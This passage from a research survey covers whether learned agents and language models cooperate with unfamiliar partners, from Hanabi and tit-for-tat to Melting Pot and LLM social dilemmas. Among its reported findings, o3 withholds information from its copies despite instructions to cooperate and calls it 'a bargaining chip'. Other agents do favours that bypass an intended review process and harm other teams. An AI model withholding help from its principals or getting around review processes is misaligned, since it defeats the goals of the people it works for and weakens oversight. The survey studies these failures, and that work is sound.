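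The human clone learned the common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly more than the level-5 agents' 56.8. But after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. The clone of level-5 play kept most of the original agents' pattern, so cloning from this much data can work. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the human clone lost the conventions that were rare in its training data.

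The choice of partner weakens this conclusion. A level-5 agent hardly ever uses a hint about one card to recommend another. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would respond to an apparent finesse by playing the card the convention calls for, which would often be wrong with this partner. The clone of level-5 play didn't have this problem because it shared its partner's conventions. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the other clone did badly because it hadn't learned the convention or because its partner didn't use it. Pairing that clone with people who know the system would help distinguish these explanations.

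Fukushima and Puphal didn't test Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Those proxies drew on far more games and may well have kept more of the rare conventions. When Fukushima and Puphal cloned level-5 agents from 20,000 games instead of 1,858, the correlation with the original pattern rose from 0.84 to 0.97. But good average scores wouldn't show that a proxy had kept the rare conventions. Fewer than 3% of people's plays come just after a colour hint about another card, so a proxy could miss every finesse and still look human in most of its moves.

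## Does learned cooperation survive new partners when interests conflict?

In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players receive the same reward, so a stranger's odd move may be a mistake or part of an unfamiliar convention, but not an attempt to profit at the agent's expense. In a mixed-motive game, the stranger may also be trying to exploit the agent, so the agent has to judge its partner's intentions and conventions.

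The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use these payoffs, with the agent's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

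A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. In a single round, each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

Repeating the game makes cooperation worthwhile in principle, because players can reward and punish each other, but agents often don't learn to cooperate through ordinary training. When Morri and colleagues trained two agents together with the standard algorithm PPO, the pair scored a combined 2 points per round, the score for mutual defection. Comparing self-play with cross-play wouldn't reveal this problem, because two agents from separate runs that have learned to defect score as much together as with their training partners.

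An agent that always cooperates can be exploited. Morri and colleagues built one to raise its partner's reward as well as its own. It cooperated fully with a copy of itself, but when paired with a PPO agent, it earned 0.7 points per round while the PPO agent earned 3.7.

### Tit-for-tat without a "defect" button

*Tit-for-tat*, the classic strategy for cooperating without being easily exploited, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, it earns 30 points with another tit-for-tat player. With a partner who always defects, it earns 9, only 1 point less than it would have earned by defecting throughout.

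But most games have no single action called "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, studied Coins, a game in which a red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin but loses 2 whenever the partner takes a coin of the player's colour. Cooperating means leaving coins of the partner's colour alone, which takes a sequence of movements.

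Their method, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, starts by training two policies. One learns to maximise the two players' combined reward, and the other learns to maximise only its own. The agent begins a game with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total, $W_t$, of what its partner has gained by departing from cooperation:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^C).$$

Here $a_t$ is the partner's action in state $s_t$, and $a_t^C$ is the action the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place. $Q$ is the partner's expected reward after an action if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the difference by simulating the rest of the game after each action.

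When $W_t$ passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than $\alpha$ times what it gained. Suppose the partner has gained 3 points by grabbing coins, $\alpha$ is 2, and the partner loses half a point in each step of mutual defection. The punishment then lasts 13 steps, and the agent cooperates again afterward, whatever the partner did during those steps.

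Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent with three others in Coins. One, Grim, defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner does anything that Grim's cooperative policy would not have done.

| Strategy | Score with its own kind | Score with a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
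| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only approximate tit-for-tat cooperates with agents that use the same strategy, limits its losses to defectors and gives its partner an incentive to cooperate. Grim fails because it responds to its partner's actions instead of their effects. If a partner takes a slightly different route to its own coin, Grim treats the detour as defection, while approximate tit-for-tat ignores it because the partner gains nothing from it.

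The same approach can teach a selfish partner to cooperate. In Coins, a learning agent paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it, but one paired with approximate tit-for-tat learned to cooperate. Morri and colleagues built a similar agent that doesn't need to know its partner's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it brought a PPO partner to almost full cooperation, with a combined score of 5.99 out of 6. The partner kept learning throughout, though, so the experiment didn't test cooperation at a first meeting. Punishment helped less in a game where one player has to clean a river so that apples grow. The pair's combined score was 16 with the punishing agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, although both scores varied a lot between runs.

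Punishing the wrong partner can also do harm. After one accidental defection, *tit-for-tat* players can fall into a cycle in which each copies the other's last retaliation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes a worse version among agents that try to infer whether a partner is hostile. An accident can convince one agent that its partner is hostile, so it retaliates. The partner correctly concludes that this retaliation is deliberate and retaliates in turn. Both agents may end up defecting permanently, even though neither intended to. This doesn't happen with a fixed tit-for-tat partner, because that partner has no beliefs about the agent for an accident to change.

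### Two fair outcomes and no agreement

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume there is only one way to share the gains from cooperation, and say that choosing between several would be a separate problem. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied that problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They imagine, for example, two companies that each train a negotiating agent without coordinating before the agents meet.

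Their simplest game has two players who each choose B or S, over and over:

| | Second player: B | Second player: S |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match, so neither can gain by defecting from an agreement. But the first player prefers B and the second prefers S, and a neutral observer could defend either choice:

- If the aim is the highest total, the players should choose B, which gives 5 points instead of 4.
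- If the aim is to do the best for whoever gets less, they should choose S, where that player gets 2 points instead of 1.
- If the aim is the highest *product* of the two payoffs, they should toss a coin that both can see. B and S each have a product of 4, while the coin gives them 3 and 1.5 points on average, for a product of 4.5.

Each of these aims is a *welfare function*, a rule for scoring outcomes by how good they are for the players together. All three are impartial, so swapping the players' names wouldn't change the score. In a symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), impartial rules all lead to the coin toss, which gives both players 2.5 on average. Impartiality can also rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial rule would score (1, 11) above (15, 10). But it doesn't determine a single outcome for the game in the table. If the first player learned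 to maximise the total and the second learned to maximise equality, the first will keep choosing B and the second S, and both will get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

Two of the four games compared, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are the B-or-S game and a version of Coins with a bargaining problem. In that version, both players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them benefits more. A player can also act alone to take a "disagreement coin" of its own colour. Always collecting cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, but a fairer arrangement lets the player who benefits less take a disagreement coin now and then.

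Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was approximate tit-for-tat, adapted so that its cooperative policy could maximise any welfare function. They used two welfare functions, the agents' total reward and that total minus a penalty for inequality. The second, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no built-in welfare function. A LOLA agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns.

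In the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents generally still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and much more when they had different ones. An outcome counted as a full success if it was the best possible under any of the welfare functions in the comparison, so the low scores reflect a failure to reach any of the fair outcomes.

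LOLA agents failed with new partners in the B-or-S game even though no one had given them different ideas of fairness. Some training runs settled on B and others on S, much as self-play pairs settle on different levers, except that players in the lever game don't care which lever they agree on. In the bargaining version of Coins, LOLA runs mostly settled near the equal outcome, so there was little disagreement to cause failures.

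### When another norm looks like defection

Approximate tit-for-tat fails differently in the two bargaining games. In the B-or-S game, a partner who insists on S gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get from B. The agent's running total of what its partner gains by departing from B therefore never rises, so the agent keeps choosing B and neither punishes its partner nor adapts to it.

In the bargaining version of Coins, a partner trained for equality sometimes takes a disagreement coin. An agent trained to maximise the total reward treats this as a gain at its expense and punishes the partner. Both agents are trained to cooperate, but they differ in what they treat as cooperation.

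As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of approximate tit-for-tat starts with one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. When the partner doesn't behave as expected, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another welfare function. If it does, the agent picks again at random from its own list. If not, it punishes the partner.

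The scores below are for the bargaining version of Coins, where 1 is a full success. Rows show which norms one player accepts, and columns show which the other accepts.

| | Total only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 comes from two players who insist on different norms. It rises to 0.69 if the second player becomes flexible and to 0.91 if the first does. If the players swap norms, the score is 0.92 even when neither is flexible. This is probably because only the player who benefits less from the cooperation coins has a reason to take disagreement coins. If that player aims for the highest total, it never does anything its partner would punish.

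In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the players' lists had no welfare function in common, but a designer has to write those lists. The method also assumes that each player knows the other's rewards, while real negotiators often have a reason to misstate what they want.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

A flexible agent can also get a worse deal. In the B-or-S game, suppose the first player will accept either norm and meets a second player who insists on S. The first player gives in and gets 2 points per round instead of 4. The second gets 2 instead of 1, so its designer has a reason to build a stubborn agent. The first player's designer has the same reason to build an agent that insists on B, but if both agents are stubborn, both get 0.

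Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully escape this trade-off. Suppose each norm is an *equilibrium*, which means that neither player can gain by abandoning it alone. Suppose also that the first player follows B while the second follows S. The first player can get at most 2, because S is an equilibrium and its partner is following S. The second can get at most 1, because B is an equilibrium and its partner is following B. Their best possible result is (2, 1), which is worse than either agreement for one player and no better for the other.

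An agent can do better than this with partners who follow other norms only if it yields in some situations where its equilibrium policy would not. A partner can then gain by insisting on its own norm. The agent can limit this loss by yielding less often to norms that are worse for it, but it will then fail more often with partners who follow those norms.

### Melting Pot

These games have only two players and a few possible norms. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much broader test, with 21 games for two to sixteen players and more than 80 test scenarios. Researchers can train a population of agents in a game for as long as they like. They then test the population without further training, in the same game, with *background players* it has never met.

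Leibo and colleagues explain the types of test with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars, which may be a small minority or the majority of cars on the road. Similarly, the trained agents are visitors among many background players in some scenarios, and residents with a few unfamiliar visitors in others. A third type of test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

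To create the background players, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with special rewards and often used hand-written rules to combine several behaviours. In the game Clean Up, players earn points by picking berries, which grow more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others. One type of background player, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning.

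Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents, which maximised their own reward, and *prosocial* agents, which maximised the average reward of all the players, using three learning algorithms for each. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests. In Stag Hunt, a game where cooperating is rewarded only if the partner also cooperates, two of the three prosocial populations did about as well as the selfish ones in training, but with strangers they scored close to random play. They had trained only with other cooperators and hadn't learned to deal with defectors. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

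The main score counts only the trained agents' rewards, so an agent that others exploit scores low even if it makes everyone else better off. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' rewards, which were higher on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were mainly games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn, such as a version of Overcooked. Maximising a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell whether its own actions helped, and some agents may learn to leave the work to others.

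*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the test to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up and some games about sharing a limited harvest. The reversal in Stag Hunt suggests that results for a single game depend heavily on the training setup and the choice of background players. The new version also included Coins, where none of the agents learned to cooperate. Their scores looked good only because the scale compared them with random play, which does extremely badly in that game.

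These were standard algorithms of the time, and Agapiou and colleagues didn't tune them carefully. *Melting Pot Contest* describes a 2023 competition that invited other researchers to do better at adapting to new partners. The competition drew 23 teams, and the final round used 51 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. The winner submitted a policy with hand-written rules for each game.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results to test whether the highest-scoring entries were also the most cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each entry's scores to estimate how likely the entry was to have each ability and how well it did when a scenario didn't require one. The high-scoring entries did especially well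 when the abilities weren't required, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions.

The estimates are rough, because some of the abilities were needed in only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly. Still, they are a reason not to treat a high Melting Pot score as proof that an agent is cooperative. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends this kind of test to language-model agents.

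### Learning to infer the partner during a game

A prosocial agent trained only with cooperators has no practice telling them from defectors. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained selfish agents with a wide mixture of partners and found that these agents learned to cooperate with one another.

The experiment used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. An agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a partner that followed a fixed strategy. That strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round, and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves. It did so *in context*,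 meaning that it adapted to earlier rounds of the game while its network stayed the same.

With this mixture, agents using either of two learning algorithms moved towards cooperation. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or told the agents at the start of each game whom they were playing. The agents therefore needed both varied partners and a reason to infer the partner's strategy during the game.

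Weis and colleagues trace the selfish agents' cooperation to *extortion*, a strategy in which an agent makes cooperation just worthwhile for its partner and keeps most of the benefit. Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point but gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next round, so a partner that adapts will learn to cooperate every time. The partner then earns an average of only 0.2 points per round and the extorter earns 1.4, whereas each would earn 1 if both always cooperated.

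Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only with fixed strategies. It learned to identify a partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They then trained two extorters together. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, as training continued, from one game to the next.

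In the example above, each extorter becomes the other's target. Each gains more by cooperating than it loses, so both have a reason to cooperate more. In the full mixture, the fixed strategies keep the agents adapting, which makes them susceptible to this pressure from other learners.

With one of the two algorithms, some pairs of extorters reached cooperation but later returned to mutual defection. The agents were small networks playing a single game, and those that learned to cooperate had trained in the same pool, so their success does not show that they would cooperate with separately trained partners. The prisoner's dilemma also does not test whether they could agree on how to share the gains, which Stastny and colleagues' separately trained agents failed to do.

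The cooperation also depended on the partner's ability to respond. The agents mostly defected when they recognised a fixed strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, didn't reward cooperation. A partner who always cooperated would give them no reason to cooperate, and would probably fare no better than Morri and colleagues' unconditional cooperator did with PPO.

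## Do language-model agents cooperate with partners they were not trained with?

Nearly all the agents described so far began with an untrained policy and learned everything from the game. If two cooks came to use an onion as a signal, its meaning came only from their own training. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text before it plays any game. That text includes descriptions of how people divide work, take turns, bargain and keep promises. A language model can also talk, so it can ask its partner what an unfamiliar signal means.

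Two language models trained by different companies already share a language, which should help them cooperate because they don't have to invent one. They may also behave similarly, since companies train their models on overlapping text. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cite evidence that models from different laboratories make similar errors and strategic choices.

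In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Two copies of a language model share all their habits too, but they have usually never practised the task together. Pairing them tests whether the model can coordinate without practice, while pairing it with a different model also tests whether it can handle a partner with different habits. Many of the experiments below use only copies.

### Two halves of a maze

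*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each receive a map with about half the squares hidden, but together the maps show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move and can make only one at a time. Nobody tells them how to describe a square or who should propose the next step. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracts the agreed route from the finished conversation.

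If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents stop $b$ steps from the goal, they score

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

Reaching the goal scores 1, and getting halfway along an eight-step route scores 0.5.

Davidson and colleagues compared three conditions. Each model first solved mazes alone with the full map, and about half the models did this almost perfectly. It then worked alone with both half-maps, which made about a third of the models significantly worse. Finally, it worked with a copy of itself, with each holding one half-map. Nearly every model did worse with its copy than alone, so having to work through conversation caused much of the loss. Performance dropped most for small models made by *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate a larger one. GPT-5 nano, for example, did far worse with its copy than GPT-5 did.

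Agents that share a language can still use conflicting conventions, as two copies of Grok 3 did in a conversation about a maze. One copy wrote coordinates as row and then column, and the other read them as column and then row. Both conventions are common in human writing. The maze started at (1,1) and ended at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the copies didn't notice the problem at first.

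A good opening message can prevent this. OpenAI's o3 began by defining the coordinates, fixing the starting square and requesting the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini did little more than explain the map symbols. When Davidson and colleagues paired the two models, they scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly imitated its style and stopped trying to establish the whole map.

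In a further test, a weaker model replaced o3 after the start of a conversation. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the score of two weak models. When o3 instead replaced one of two weak models partway through, it helped less the longer the two had already talked. Unlike Hanabi players during play, these agents can agree on a code in their first message, but the weaker models often didn't try to.

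Pairs of different models rarely did better than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, and some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1 mini, did worse than either model did with its own copy. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, although it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Davidson and colleagues call this an affinity for models of the same family. It may arise because models from one company write in a similar way and misunderstand each other less, rather than from a preference.

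### Two programmers and one code base

Programmers often face a problem similar to the maze tasks when they change the same program at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source software libraries. Two agents each receive a description of a different new feature to add. The features are compatible, but they usually affect overlapping parts of the code. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can message the other at any time. At the end, the testing software merges the two sets of changes and checks whether both features work. If the changes can't be merged, both agents fail.

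When each agent built one of two features, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the single agent saw both descriptions while each member of a pair saw only its own. But the two agents in a pair could have told each other everything they needed to know.

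Communication did reduce the number of conflicting edits, yet it didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found three common problems in the conversations:

- Agents sent vague or repetitive messages, ignored direct questions, or answered too late to affect the other agent's work.
- They agreed on where each would edit and then edited somewhere else.
- They misjudged what their partner knew or planned, and overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly.

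Agents that broke an agreement seem more likely to have lost track of what they had promised than to have been unwilling to cooperate, since a failed merge counts against both agents and neither gains from it. A few pairs did coordinate well by clearly dividing the work or the files. The gap between single agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, a single agent often failed too, so adding a partner could not lower the success rate as much.

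### Unable to help, or unwilling?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these two explanations. Ten agents, with 100 pieces of information scattered among them, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of the pieces. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents lose nothing by asking for information or sending it, and a sender keeps its own copy.

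An agent's individual revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so helping a colleague neither raises nor lowers it. However, every agent has instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks by requesting everything it lacks, answering every request and submitting each task when it is ready.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program makes the requests, agents only have to answer them and submit their work, so a low score may mean that they aren't helping. When a program answers the requests, agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests that they lack skill. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of 204.

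| Model | No automation | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied information when asked but was bad at requesting it. Its score rose from 30.5% to 86.4% when a program made the requests on its behalf, but stayed low when a program only answered requests. o3 showed the reverse pattern. It completed nearly all the tasks when the information arrived automatically, so it had the necessary skill, but very few when its copies had to supply the information to one another.

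The agents also wrote private notes each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched them for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining and o3 could keep the information after sharing it.

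Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the models that withhold help, but the evidence is weaker. Without automation, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached half the maximum score. The score fell to 17.2% when a program sent the requests instead, which should not have affected the agents' willingness to help. The program sends requests to the listed holders every round, so the agents may have lost track among the many messages. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks they had all the information for, down from 95%, and this failure has nothing to do with withholding help. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained the phrases about withholding or leverage.

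Small changes made the unhelpful models much more helpful. When Yadav and colleagues spelled out three steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready), GPT-5 mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%. Paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. o3's unhelpfulness therefore depended heavily on the instructions and rewards. Hiding the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes raised the output of five of the eight models by 22 to 114%, perhaps because those models stopped treating the task as a contest. Hiding this information made little difference to the two Gemini models and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

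Across all eight models, general ability and performance were almost unrelated, although o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini. The title suggests that stronger models may cooperate less, but eight models are too few to settle the question. All ten agents in each game ran the same model, so the experiment shows that some models fail to help even their own copies, but it doesn't test how they treat strangers.

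Newer models can also cooperate too readily. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested pairs of agents running GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two agents had separate tasks and no reward for helping each other, but they often did favours that bypassed the intended review process, and some harmed other teams. Both agents ran the same model here too, so the study doesn't show whether they would help a different model as readily.

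### When each agent wants more for itself

The agents in all these experiments had no reason to compete. A 2024 contest in the tradition of Melting Pot tested language-model agents in situations where their interests partly conflicted. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of scenario. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games like the prisoner's dilemma.

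Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding program, which controlled, for example, what the agent remembered and what questions it considered before acting. The organisers then tested the agents in new versions of the stories, with characters the agents hadn't met. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agent was in the majority in some tests and a lone visitor in others. The best entries also played with one another.

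The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. When a story called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion.

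Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice stories. The teams may have fitted their agents too closely to those stories, much as self-play fits an agent to its training partner. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced meaningless answers, which lowers a score for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The result is a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

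*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simpler games. It paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in every combination, so most games were between different models. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

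Nearly all the models defected nearly every time when they played this game and three similar ones only once. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. These results are little evidence of the models' disposition, because the instructions told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that. A more useful question is whether the models recognise when cooperating would earn them more points.

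Tewolde and colleagues tested this by changing the rules. When two models played repeatedly, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. This gives selfish players a good reason to cooperate with a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. A player who always cooperates earns $5 \times 2 = 10$ points on average, while one who defects from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining four, or 7 in total.

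On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 across the four games in single rounds and 0.59 when they kept the same partner. They averaged only 0.32 when they changed partners every round and saw a record of each new partner's recent behaviour. When the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average was 0.23. The margins of error are wide enough that the fuller record may not have lowered payoffs, but it clearly didn't raise them much.

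A record of past behaviour can support cooperation among strangers, but only if players respond to it, for example by refusing to cooperate with those who have defected. The models made little use of these records. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

Formal agreements worked better. The payoff rose to 0.70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone used the mediator. It reached 0.80 when players could sign contracts that paid or charged them for particular actions. Both arrangements reduce the need to predict what a stranger will do, although someone has to enforce them.

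Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as models that did poorly in repeated games lost users. In single rounds, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Competition between models therefore increased cooperation in repeated play, where cooperating was profitable, and nearly eliminated it in single rounds, where it was already rare.

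### Do models favour their own kind?

If models treat similar partners better, tests that pair a model with copies of itself will overstate how well it cooperates with strangers. In an August 2026 study, Kundu and colleagues told a model how similar its partner was, as a percentage, before they played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They tested nine models, ten times at each level of similarity.

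Six of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

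This looks like loyalty, but a selfish calculation can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model treats the similarity score $b$ as the probability that its partner will make the same choice, and assumes that the partner will otherwise defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns

$$2b + 0 \times (1-b) = 2b$$

on average, while defecting earns 1. Cooperation is then the better choice when $b$ is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as an independent decision-maker, and on that view defecting always pays.

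The models' written reasoning supports the selfish explanation. Kundu and colleagues had another model look for 17 kinds of justification in it. Maximising one's own points was an important reason at every level of similarity. The argument that a similar partner will reach the same conclusion became more common as similarity rose, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. This reasoning fits how the models behaved when the payoffs changed, although written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acted as it did.

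The calculation can't explain all of the models' behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a partner will play. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available, so the word "similar" seems to have some effect of its own.

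Models that meet as strangers need some way to get a similarity score. Kundu and colleagues tried two ways of producing one and then had the models play each other. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers to very difficult exam questions, scores were low and nearly all the models defected. The average payoff was 1.02, where full cooperation would give 2. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. The models judged themselves alike even though their answers were quite different. A stranger could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

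There is little evidence of favouritism. These models cooperate with similar partners largely because they expect to gain from it, and they can expect the same from another developer's model if it seems similar enough. A clearer test of loyalty would let a model help either a copy of itself or a different model when its own reward doesn't depend on the choice. Yadav and colleagues' ten-agent company could be used for this test if the agents ran different models.

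### What further training does

Developers also train language models further with reinforcement learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects cooperation. It trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in games with copies of themselves, rewarding each agent for its own points. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the choices renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't just recall the famous game. Every model at first earned more than mutual defection would give, but they all gradually shifted to defection during training.

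The same happened in two games about dividing goods. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players share ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

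The best joint plan is for the players to be honest about their hands and give all ten coins to the winner. Together they then earn 100 points per round, which averages 50 each because each player wins about half the time. If both always demand all ten coins, they get five each, so the winner earns 50 points and the loser 5, for an average of 27.5. Ordinary training led to this second result, with the agents telling each other the truth about their hands and then demanding all ten coins.

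One remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined points. When paired together, agents trained this way earned 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. When paired with the greedy agents, which they had never met in training, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. They had learned to be generous but not to stop when a partner took advantage of them. The same thing happened to Morri and colleagues' unconditional cooperator.

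Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An action's *advantage* is how much better the game went after it than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment gives the first player's action in round $t$ the credit

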